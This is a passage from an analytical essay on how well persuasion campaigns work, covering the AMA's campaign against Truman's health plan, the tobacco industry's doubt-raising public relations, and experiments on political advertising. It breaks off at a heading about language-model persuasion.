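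The result for opinion is shakier than the one for enrollment. Alsan and Neberai assigned each poll respondent's exposure to advertising partly by whether the respondent had finished high school. When they instead used only the number of pamphlets and advertisements per person, the effect on approval shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the effect on enrollment hardly changed. Better-educated people probably read more newspapers, but they may also have turned against Truman's plan for reasons unrelated to the advertising. The regressions control for education but apparently don't allow its influence to change over time.

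The polls are also badly timed. The main analysis includes none between April 1946 and March 1949, so approval could have fallen before Whitaker and Baxter started work. Three of the five later polls date from 1949, before the eagle advertisement appeared, so the advertising can't explain any fall they show.

The effect also looks too large for the number of pamphlets and advertisements involved. An additional standard deviation of exposure means only one more pamphlet or advertisement in circulation for every ten people. If each reached one person, a 5-point fall would mean that about 73% of the supporters reached had changed their minds (0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.684)). DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion rates for partisan news were between 10% and 20%, and field experiments on modern political advertising usually find very small effects. The message must have reached more people than this calculation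 assumes, because families share newspapers and doctors can talk to patients without handing over a pamphlet. Even so, the exposure measure may also reflect other characteristics of these places.

Fear of communism, which was growing in the same years, is one possible explanation. Alsan and Neberai checked a random sample of other advertisements that ran in the same newspapers a month before the campaign's. Fewer than 1% contained words such as "socialism" or "freedom", compared with about 90% of the campaign's. Other advertisers therefore rarely used the theme, but readers may already have been worried about communism. Alsan and Neberai also concluded from polls that exposure to the campaign was unrelated to people's answers to questions about Russia. However, their statistical test suggests that views of Russia were already moving differently in high- and low-exposure places before the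 campaign (p = 0.002). This makes the Cold War harder to rule out, though it doesn't prove that it explains the result.

The campaign probably turned some people against the plan, since it's hard to see how so much one-sided material could have had no effect. But the 5-to-7-point estimate is much less reliable than the enrollment estimate.

### Did it change Congress?

Alsan and Neberai found 225 petitions on health insurance in the National Archives, compared with about a dozen each on the Korean War and on strengthening the United Nations. On average, about 14 civic groups per 100,000 residents passed a resolution, and places with one standard deviation more exposure to the campaign had 4.6 more.

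The campaign's vocabulary also spread to Congress, where members increasingly spoke of "compulsory" health insurance and less often of "national" or "government" insurance. Alsan and Neberai used GPT-4o to classify 533 passages in which legislators mentioned health insurance. Republicans from places with one standard deviation more exposure to the campaign were 3.7 percentage points more likely to oppose the plan, but Democrats showed no such pattern. Since 86% of the Republican passages were hostile anyway, this mostly means that Republican opposition became slightly more uniform.

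Congress held no vote on the plan itself. The closest substitute was a pair of votes, in 1949 and 1950, on whether to turn Ewing's agency into a cabinet department, which the AMA also opposed. Exposure made no difference to the votes cast on the floor. When Alsan and Neberai added the recorded positions of absent members, Republicans with one more standard deviation of exposure were 5.3 percentage points more likely to oppose Ewing. They found no clear effect on House elections, but counties with different exposure had already been diverging politically, so that comparison can't show whether there was an effect.

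Truman's plan might have failed even without the campaign. Congress had failed to pass similar bills introduced in 1943 and 1945, before Whitaker and Baxter were involved nationally. Many Democrats in the new majority were southern conservatives who often voted with Republicans. The campaign may have stopped a bill that had a real chance of passing, or it may have only made a likely defeat certain.

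### Why this was a favourable case

Whitaker and Baxter had advantages that the manufacturers had lacked in selling free enterprise, although a single campaign can't show which mattered most. The most obvious advantage was the doctors, whom patients already trusted on medical questions and met in private, with nobody from the other side present. Pamphlets raised enrollment most in states where more doctors belonged to the AMA, as one would expect if doctors' own involvement mattered. But Alsan and Neberai could not separate the overall effect of the doctors' half of the campaign from that of the advertising half, so the evidence that a trusted messenger made the difference is suggestive at best. A chatbot can also talk to people one at a time, but it doesn't start with the trust that a family doctor has.

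The proposal was also unfamiliar. Most Americans had no health insurance, so they had little experience with which to check claims about either system. Much of the 68% approval may have been mild support from people who had not thought very hard about the idea.

The plan's supporters were weak. The Committee for the Nation's Health, the main group campaigning for it, took in $104,000 in 1949, about a thirtieth of the AMA's fundraising target. Truman's officials drew up their own publicity campaign but dropped it, partly because they feared the executive branch would be accused of lobbying. A 1947 law also restricted what unions could spend on politics.

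The AMA also only had to stop a bill. Supporters needed a majority in both houses, and the bill could stall at any point along the way. People could already buy private plans, but they couldn't join Truman's until Congress passed it.

The AMA later fought Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, and lost in 1965. Private plans had typically excluded the elderly, so doctors had much less to offer as an alternative. Politics had also changed, but the contrast fits Whitaker's belief that selling private insurance was the most important part of the 1949 plan.

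Private insurance may also explain how the campaign's influence could last. In polls from 1946, 1991 and 2010, people with private insurance were 8 to 13 percentage points less likely than others to favour a larger federal role in health insurance. They may have differed in other ways, so the polls don't prove that having insurance changed their views. But people who had bought insurance would still have had it after forgetting the campaign's advertisements.

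## What did the tobacco industry's public relations achieve?

Unlike the AMA, which had one bill to stop, the cigarette companies faced medical research that kept getting stronger. They hired a PR firm at the end of 1953 and disputed the research in public for more than four decades. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of internal papers, so the campaign is unusually well documented. It seems to have helped the companies most in legislatures and courtrooms. It may also have slowed the public's acceptance of the cancer findings by a few years, but nobody has a good estimate of how many people it kept smoking.

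### The cancer findings and the "Frank Statement"

A few doctors had suspected for decades that cigarettes caused lung cancer. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, recounts that in 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared patients who had the disease with people who did not, and found a strong association with smoking. Other researchers then followed healthy smokers and non-smokers to see who died. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* reports one result in which smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the risk of dying from lung cancer by 40. Late in 1953, newspapers reported that researchers had caused cancer in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin.

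That December, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and brought in Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential PR firm. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes the firm's memos from that month. The executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". On Christmas Eve, the firm's staff described the link between smoking and cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" and complained that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health".

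John Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. He doubted that advertising could restore confidence, because readers know that advertisers serve their own interests. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) reports that he also rejected personal attacks on the researchers and blanket assurances of safety. Scientists were seen as disinterested, and Hill wanted the industry to benefit from that reputation by paying for research. Doing so would imply that the existing studies were inadequate, as PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* points out, and would make the companies look like participants in the science rather than opponents of it. Bernays had done something similar with the doctors who endorsed a big breakfast, but the health stakes were much lower.

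Despite Hill's doubts about advertising, the campaign opened with an advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). It appeared on 4 January in 448 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored it. They acknowledged that the doctors behind the mouse experiments were "of professional standing", but cited unnamed authorities for the claim that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health and promised to pay for research through a new committee under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

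The phrase "no proof" was shrewd because it left the standard of proof open. Accounts still differ on when scientists settled the matter. *Molecular mechanisms* gives 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, which went against the companies, Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists reached a consensus only at the end of that period. So for up to ten years, the companies could ask for more research without sounding absurd.

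Some executives may have sincerely expected the findings to be proved wrong, but their own scientists were less optimistic. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Five years later, a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he had met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

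### Keeping the question open

Hill & Knowlton ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific director, the biologist Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists the council had funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

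The companies could say truthfully that they were spending millions on science and waiting for the results. They did not need to corrupt their grantees, most of whom believed that smoking caused disease. When the companies needed particular conclusions, they chose more carefully what to fund. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how industry lawyers helped select projects, and Kessler's opinion has sections on "special projects" and on accounts that the lawyers managed. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* reports that by the 1970s the industry was secretly funding social scientists to write about the benefits of smoking.

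Hill & Knowlton also looked for scientists who already doubted the cancer link and publicized their views. The industry sent a booklet to 176,800 doctors and sent 350,000 reprints to journalists, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate denial, which cite the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway for the first figure and Brandt for the second. The notes also quote a 1962 Hill & Knowlton script that listed other possible causes of lung cancer, such as viruses and air pollution, with the caveat that none of them necessarily "holds the final answer".

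The firm pressed editors and broadcasters to present both sides. Oreskes and Conway particularly emphasize this tactic, because a reporter who quotes one scientist who accepts the link between smoking and cancer and one who disputes it makes a small minority look like half the profession. Little promised in a 1955 television interview with Edward R. Murrow that if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the public would hear about it immediately.

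The best-known description of the industry's strategy dates from 1969, fifteen years after the strategy began. In a document that SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces, a Brown & Williamson employee suggested adding arguments about health to cigarette advertisements and wrote, "Doubt is our product, since it is the best means of competing" with what the public already took to be fact. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called it a "holding strategy", which in the wording SourceWatch quotes meant "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The claim about not denying it was not quite true, since the chairman of Philip Morris had said on national television in 1971 that the company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous.

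### What the public believed

The campaign did not stop people from hearing that smoking might cause lung cancer. Gallup found that 83% of Americans had heard or read this by January 1954, and 90% by June. The American Cancer Society's 1957 report reached 77% of the public, a share George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals" (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018, *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*). The companies could only hope to influence whether people accepted the findings, and many people did not. In January 1954, 41% said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, 31% said it wasn't and 29% had no opinion.

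Gallup first asked that question five days after the "Frank Statement" appeared, so we can't tell whether the advertisement had already lowered belief. Belief had reached 50% by June 1957. In the next seven polls that Duch and colleagues list, up to July 1963, it moved between 44% and 55% with no clear trend, although the medical evidence kept growing. In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking caused lung cancer. Belief was 62% that March, nine points higher than the previous July. Marist Poll overstates this change when it writes that public perception "shifted almost overnight".

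A successful doubt campaign would produce a plateau like this one. But people may also have been waiting for an official verdict, which was reasonable if scientists had not yet reached a consensus. In Canada, belief was 38% in 1954 and 54% in 1963, almost the same as in the United States. If the American campaign had kept belief down, it should have been higher in Canada. But Canadians read and watched much of the same media, so the campaign probably affected them too. The polls are consistent with a campaign that kept belief about ten points lower for six or seven years or one that had very little effect.

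The companies eventually lost this argument, as belief in the general link passed 80% in 1977 and reached 94% in 1990. Doubt about personal risk seems to have lasted longer. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers answered "true" or "don't know" to the statement that smoking in moderation is safe.

### Did it keep people smoking?

Smoking fell much later than disbelief did. These are Gallup's figures for years in which it asked about both:

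| Year | Say smoking is a cause of lung cancer | Smoked in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39–41% | 45% |
| 1957 | 47–50% | 42% |
| 1969 | 70% | 40% |
| 1972 | 70% | 43% |
| 1977 | 81% | 38% |
| 1981 | 83% | 35% |
| 1990 | 94% | 27% |
| 1999 | 92% | 23% |

US government estimates show that consumption per adult dipped in 1953 and 1954, rose to a peak of about 4,300 cigarettes a year in 1963, and fell to about 2,300 by 1998. The dip suggests that the cancer news frightened some smokers, and the recovery is consistent with the companies having reassured them. However, smokers were switching in the same years to filter cigarettes, which many thought were safer.

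According to Harvard Magazine, the historian Robert Proctor considers the industry's rhetoric part of a catastrophe that killed about 100 million people worldwide in the twentieth century. On this view, the industry's reassurance gave smokers a reason to put off quitting, and a delay of a few years was enough to kill many of them. The main alternative explanation is that addiction, product design and brand advertising kept people smoking, and that the argument about science made little difference.

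Gallup's polls of smokers suggest that addiction helped keep people smoking. In 1977, when four in five Americans accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer, 66% of smokers wanted to give up and presumably could not. In 1999, 72% called themselves addicted and only 13% said they would start again if they had the choice. About seven in ten had started by the age of 18, and few teenagers consider the evidence on health risks before they start. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) examines internal papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, whose employees studied nicotine from 1962 to 1984 and privately treated it as addictive.

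Even a weak effect on smoking could have involved a lot of people. Between 1954 and 1969, belief in the cancer link rose by 29 points while smoking fell by 5. Suppose the campaign held belief down by 10 points, and belief affected smoking in that same ratio. Smoking would then have been 10 × 5/29, or about 1.7 points, higher than without the campaign. A poll with a margin of error of 3 points could easily miss a difference that small, but the United States had roughly 115 million adults in 1960, so it would be about 2 million extra smokers. This calculation is very rough, because other things changed over those fifteen years, and people who became convinced in 1960 may not have managed to quit until 1975. Still, the campaign could have kept millions of people smoking even if addiction was the main reason most smokers didn't quit.

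The two explanations also overlap. Filters were part of the product's design, but they also reassured worried smokers, and the companies advertised them as reassurance. A 1959 poll for Philip Morris found that many smokers thought cigarettes were bad for them but showed surprisingly little concern about health. They worried mainly about throat irritation and looked for filters to reduce it. The doubt campaign may have worked best by making a modest precaution seem like enough.

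It later suited the companies to argue in court that their campaign had not worked. According to Proctor in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), they defended lawsuits by claiming that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. The 1954 polls suggest that nearly everyone had heard that smoking was dangerous, but fewer than half believed it. The smokers' lawyers had an interest in showing that the campaign had worked, and much of the historical research on these papers comes from people who wanted the companies held to account. That doesn't make the research wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on the polls than on either side's account of how persuasive the campaign was.

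### Time in Congress and the courts

Panzer thought in 1972 that the strategy had worked in lawsuits and politics but was failing with the public. He was proposing a new publicity campaign, so he had a reason to say the public needed more attention, but the dates largely support his view. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes Kessler's finding that the companies aimed to defend against lawsuits and avoid regulation.

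Congress first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965, eleven years after the "Frank Statement". Gallup gives the wording as smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which was weaker than the Surgeon General's conclusion the year before. The law also barred states from requiring a stronger warning on the pack. A ban on broadcast advertising followed in 1971, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009. Smokers began suing the companies in the 1950s, and for four decades the companies paid them nothing. The industry lost its first class action in 1999.

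The campaign didn't necessarily cause all of this delay, since governments had their own reasons to move slowly. Berridge's *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* attributes Britain's early response partly to the industry's role and partly to the financial importance of tobacco. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, also blames universities, foundations and health organizations for preferring more research to action. The AMA, which had been so effective against Truman, officially called smoking a serious hazard in 1964. Yet in History News Network's *A Dissenting View of Robert Proctor by a Fellow Anti-Smoking Advocate*, an anti-smoking campaigner remembers the AMA as still silent in 1977, and still taking research money from cigarette makers.

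The documents show that the companies were deliberately stalling. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British-based tobacco company. The company knew that voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling did not work, and promoted them to head off compulsory rules. Stalling this way requires persuading relatively few people. A legislator who would rather not act can point to an unfinished debate, and a jury can decide that a smoker hasn't proved what made him ill.

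### How the campaign came apart

The Surgeon General's 1964 report was the first serious setback for the industry's public relations campaign. Its committee drew on 25 studies comparing patients with other people and seven that followed smokers over time. In those seven, smokers died of lung cancer at about 11 times the rate of non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains that the committee dismissed the American Tobacco Company's studies of its own workers for "major defects". The company had found no excess deaths among these workers, who smoked heavily, but it had compared them with the general population. That population includes people too ill to work, so workers are healthier on average and the comparison could hide the harm from smoking.

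After 1964 the companies could still call the question open, but doing so now contradicted an official review as well as individual researchers. Insiders knew this was coming. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote a memo assessing how much the review would hurt the industry. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, stole the memo along with many other papers. Lawyers passed the papers to Congress, and the researcher Stanton Glantz received a set from someone calling himself "Mr. Butts". The first academic studies of the papers appeared in 1995.

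By then more than nine in ten Americans already accepted that smoking caused lung cancer, so the leak could change few minds about that. It did change the argument about blame, because smokers' lawyers could now show that the companies had known cigarettes were harmful and denied it. In the 1999 class action, according to California Healthline's *Industry Liable in Class-Action Case*, the lawyers conceded that smokers had seen the warnings and were partly responsible, but asked the jury to hold the companies partly responsible too. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who mainly blamed smokers for their health problems fell from 64% earlier in the 1990s to 55% in 1999.

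In 1998 the companies settled with most of the states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. In a separate case, Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise. She found fraud in most of the areas the government had alleged. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her ruling that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for fifty years. She ordered them to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar" and to publish corrections.

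An appeals court upheld most of this in 2009, but the companies kept contesting the details, which delayed the corrections until eleven years after the original ruling. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018.

### Why doubt was easier to sustain than belief

The tobacco companies had an easier task than the manufacturers who tried to turn the public against the New Deal. In January 1954, about 60% of Americans either rejected the link between smoking and cancer or had no opinion, and either response suited the companies nearly as well. The companies only had to give these people a reason to remain unconvinced, and smokers in particular had a strong motive to accept one. Health officials had to persuade people to adopt a new and unwelcome belief, and then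 to give up something addictive because of it.

The industry's arguments could also be weaker than its critics'. Someone trying to prove that smoking causes cancer needs an explanation that fits all the evidence, whereas someone defending doubt can mention viruses one day and air pollution the next without showing that either is the cause. Language models are well suited to producing many such objections. The tobacco case suggests that these objections are most useful before a trusted body gives its verdict, since public belief that smoking causes cancer rose soon after the Surgeon General gave his. It also suggests that delay can remain profitable long after the public stops believing the objections.

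The usual measures of persuasion, which compare opinion before and after a campaign, can also easily miss the effect of a campaign like this, because opinion doesn't move if it works perfectly. To detect the effect, researchers would need a comparison group that heard the cancer findings without the industry's reply. Such a group would have been hard to find, because by June 1954 nine in ten Americans had heard the findings and the reply had already run in 448 newspapers.

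## How much do political advertisements change votes?

Political campaigns can create the comparison group that the tobacco case lacked by choosing at random which voters to contact. In most such experiments in American general elections, one more advertisement, leaflet or visit shortly before the vote changes support for a candidate among the people who get it by less than a percentage point. Effects tend to be larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide.

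### Selling Eisenhower

In 1952 Dwight Eisenhower's presidential campaign pioneered the short television commercial, or "spot". Most strategists still preferred to buy half-hour blocks for speeches. Rosser Reeves, an advertising executive who had worked for M&M's and Colgate, talked to people who had heard Eisenhower's speeches and found they remembered little. According to PBS's *From Idea to Ad*, he then asked the pollster George Gallup what worried Americans most, and wrote spots about the three answers: corruption, the cost of living and the war in Korea. Eisenhower recorded his replies alone in a studio, and tourists recruited at Radio City Music Hall recorded the questions a few days later. One planning report was titled "A $2,000,000 Campaign to Ensure an Eisenhower Victory".

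Eisenhower's opponent, Adlai Stevenson, expected voters to be shocked. "This isn't Ivory Soap versus Palmolive," he said, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *1952 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson*. Eisenhower won by about 11 points, but a poll that March had already found him the most admired living American, and PBS concludes that he would have won easily without the spots. Their effect is unknown, and comparing states that saw many spots with states that saw few would be misleading because the campaign ran them most heavily in close states.

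Spending on political advertising passed $10.5 billion in the 2024 elections, according to *Exploring Political Ads on News and Media Websites* (2025). Campaigns are also much keener on testing than Bernays was. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) obtained the records of Swayable, a company that runs randomized survey experiments on campaigns' advertisements. Its clients included candidates in every Senate race that forecasters rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022.

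### Three weeks in Texas

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the political scientist Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomize its first television advertising. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, describes the design in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets, the researchers randomly chose the week the advertisements would start and how much airtime they would get. Every day, interviewers asked a new random sample of voters about the candidates without mentioning the advertising.

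Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements ran, and by about 6 points at the maximum volume. One week later, the effect was −0.17 points, or essentially zero. J-PAL calculates that a 5-point shift among 14 million people is 700,000 people, so at the maximum volume, which cost about $3 million a week, each convert cost less than $5. But the campaign would have had to pay every week to keep them.

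The main advertisement showed sweeping landscapes while Perry said how proud he was of Texas. It gave viewers very little to remember, so the effect of an advertisement with a damaging fact about an opponent might last longer. But the effects of advertisements have faded similarly in other campaigns.

### Forty-nine field experiments

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field studies with nine new ones. Most of the 40 tested mail, phone calls or canvassing, and relatively few tested television or online advertising. When campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman calculate that this amounts to one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most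 optimistic reading.

They designed their own studies to rule out the possibility that voters hadn't noticed the message. They worked with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers to people's doors. The canvassers talked to some voters about the candidates and to others about an unrelated subject, and the researchers compared only people who had answered the door. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was again about zero. Working America's canvassers had been effective before, raising support for their candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

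Four of the studies measured opinion both soon after an early contact and again nearer the election. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The effects are in percentage points:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
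| Ohio senator, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are distinguishable from zero. The others have margins of error of roughly 3 to 7 points, so any one study could have missed some lasting persuasion. But the early effects shrank in all four studies, which is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that persuasion measured the day after a message will last until the election.

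### What if everyone watches?

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign that almost entirely removed the problem of attention. Almost every week or two from March to November, the researchers assigned members of an online panel to watch either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. They tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. Between 91% and 96% of those shown a campaign advertisement reported having seen one, according to a later *Errata*, which corrects eight minor errors and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

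On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points on a 1–5 scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to move than party supporters. The true effects of individual advertisements seemed to vary somewhat, with a standard deviation of 2 points for vote intention, but the researchers found no type of advertisement or viewer that reliably produced large effects.

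So inattention can't be the main reason that presidential advertisements do so little. Inattention presumably reduces the effect further outside a survey. If 14% of the effect survives there, which was the median guess in Chen and colleagues' survey, 0.7 points becomes 0.1. This is close to Kalla and Broockman's average, although both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a more recent study that also found a gap between survey results and ordinary life. Thad Kousser and colleagues ran a field experiment during the 2024 election. Information meant to increase trust in elections did not raise general confidence among conservative voters in Texas, although similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments. The voters may have ignored the information, or what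 they heard from people they trusted more may have outweighed it.

### Removing the advertisements

Most of these experiments measure the effect of one extra advertisement or visit, but a whole campaign could still matter if many tiny effects add up. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

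Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarization or opinions of Donald Trump. The results rule out a change in Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations, which is very small.

The result for votes is less conclusive. Most users saw advertisements mainly from their own party, so Allcott and colleagues estimated how much these helped that party's candidate. Their best estimate is 2 net votes for every 100 users, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2, where a voter who switches sides counts as two. This is about 14 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, with a range from −1 to 30, compared with an estimate they cite of six votes per $1,000 for television. The advertising may therefore have been worth buying, but if it made Democrats slightly more likely to vote for Biden and Republicans slightly more likely to vote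 for Trump, much of the effect would cancel out across the country.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about persuasion than its size suggests, because parties weren't mainly using these platforms to persuade. Of the presidential advertisements that the control group saw on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. Independents saw the fewest of these advertisements. In 2024, Kamala Harris and Trump both still used Meta's platforms mainly to raise money, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2025).

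In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied a program that did set out to persuade. A group spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Trump, aimed at 2 million voters in five battleground states whom it considered persuadable. The program had no average effect on turnout. Turnout is public record but votes are secret, so this result doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

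Ordinary social media videos produced the most encouraging recent result for persuaders. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 campaign in which people saw roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. Their partisan preferences shifted more than they do with most well-studied campaign tactics. In one group, only about a fifth of the videos were political. People who follow a creator for months have chosen to pay attention and may come to trust the creator, which rarely happens with an advertisement. But a campaign can't easily buy that relationship with millions of people in the last weeks of an election.

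### Why are general elections so hard to move?

Kalla and Broockman argue that political advertisements change few votes mainly because of party loyalty. Voters can see on the ballot which candidate is the Democrat and which is the Republican, and most already agree with their party on the issues they care about. Learning more about a candidate's positions usually gives them another reason to vote as they would have anyway.

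Their North Carolina study was a small test of this. After talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor, which had party labels, and a race for the state supreme court, which did not. Support for the endorsed candidate rose by about 9 points in the court race and 4 in the governor's race. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure the two differ, and some people may have answered the survey with the leaflet in front of them. The comparison is still useful because the same canvassers had visited the same voters.

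What voters already know also matters. By the last weeks of a presidential race, they have heard most of what a campaign could tell them and have retained as much as they want. This would explain why late contact often fails to persuade voters even on the day it happens, before they have had time to forget it. In a race that the press barely covers, a leaflet may be a voter's first information about the candidate.

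Rival campaigns supply much of that information. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025) found in *Understanding the Message(s)* that Harris and Trump ran almost the same volume of television advertising in 2024. The experiments count against the idea that each side has a large effect and the two cancel out. The opponent's advertisements reach the treatment and control groups alike, so if each extra contact had a large effect, it would still show up as a difference between the groups. Rivals seem to matter mainly because voters who have already heard both sides have less to learn from either.

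Saturation could also contribute, since the hundredth advertisement may do less than the first. Coppock and colleagues doubt this because they found that advertisements worked about as well in battleground states, where people see many more of them, as elsewhere. But their estimate of the effect on vote intention was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1 point. That difference could easily be chance, but it is more than twice the average effect, so saturation remains possible.

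In ballot measures, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points, clearly above zero. More than half of the estimates come from one study of mailings, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. For primaries, the average was 4.5 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, and the most precise study found only 1.4 points. The overall pattern is plausible, and the Philadelphia result supports it, but the exact figure for primaries is very uncertain. Truman's health plan was unfamiliar and weakly defended, so it was probably more like a ballot measure than a presidential race.

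### When campaigns do change votes

Advertising can matter more when one side runs much more of it than the other. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which therefore saw different presidential advertising between 2004 and 2012. When one side's advantage in advertising grew by a standard deviation, its margin grew by about half a percentage point, seemingly mostly because more of its supporters turned out rather than because opponents changed their minds. Presidential candidates can rarely gain such an advantage nationwide, but it is more common further down the ballot. The Wesleyan Media Project found that Democrats heavily outspent Republicans in House and Senate races in 2024.

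Campaigns can also do better by finding the few voters who have a reason to defect. In Oregon in 2008, a group surveyed voters to find supporters of abortion rights, then mailed them information about a Republican senator who did not consistently share their view. Support moved by 3.9 points. In 2016 Working America used its early experiments to choose whom to visit later. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017). The method is expensive, and most voters never answer the surveys it depends on.

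The best-known case of lasting persuasion concerns prejudice rather than candidates. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied canvassers in Miami who talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it to what transgender people experience, rather than reciting arguments. Prejudice fell and remained lower three months later. The study involved only about 500 voters, but it shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, at least where many people hold weak views and no campaign is reminding them which side they are on.

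### The arithmetic of a close election

In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. If advertising had raised Trump's share of the vote by half a point, about 25,000 people would have switched to him (0.005 × 5,000,000). Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have moved by about 50,000 votes, more than four times Biden's lead. Even switching one voter in 800, an effect Kalla and Broockman call "substantively zero", would have moved the margin by about 12,500 votes and reversed the result, if the campaign had reached every voter.

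A campaign usually can't reach every voter, and its opponents respond. If the half-point effect applied only to the 40% of voters whom the campaign reached, the margin would have moved by 20,000 votes. A rival campaign half as effective would have cut that shift to 10,000, and Biden would still have won.

Effects of this size are also very hard to detect. In an evenly split electorate, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 80,000 people in each for a half-point difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A campaign could therefore decide a close election through an effect too small for most of the experiments described here to detect.

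But the advertising would have left 99.5% of Georgia's votes unchanged. The same half-point shift against Eisenhower in 1952 would have cut his lead from about 11 points to 10. To raise support for a policy from 40% to 60%, a campaign would need forty such shifts in the same direction, with none of them fading.

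## How persuasive are language models in experiments?

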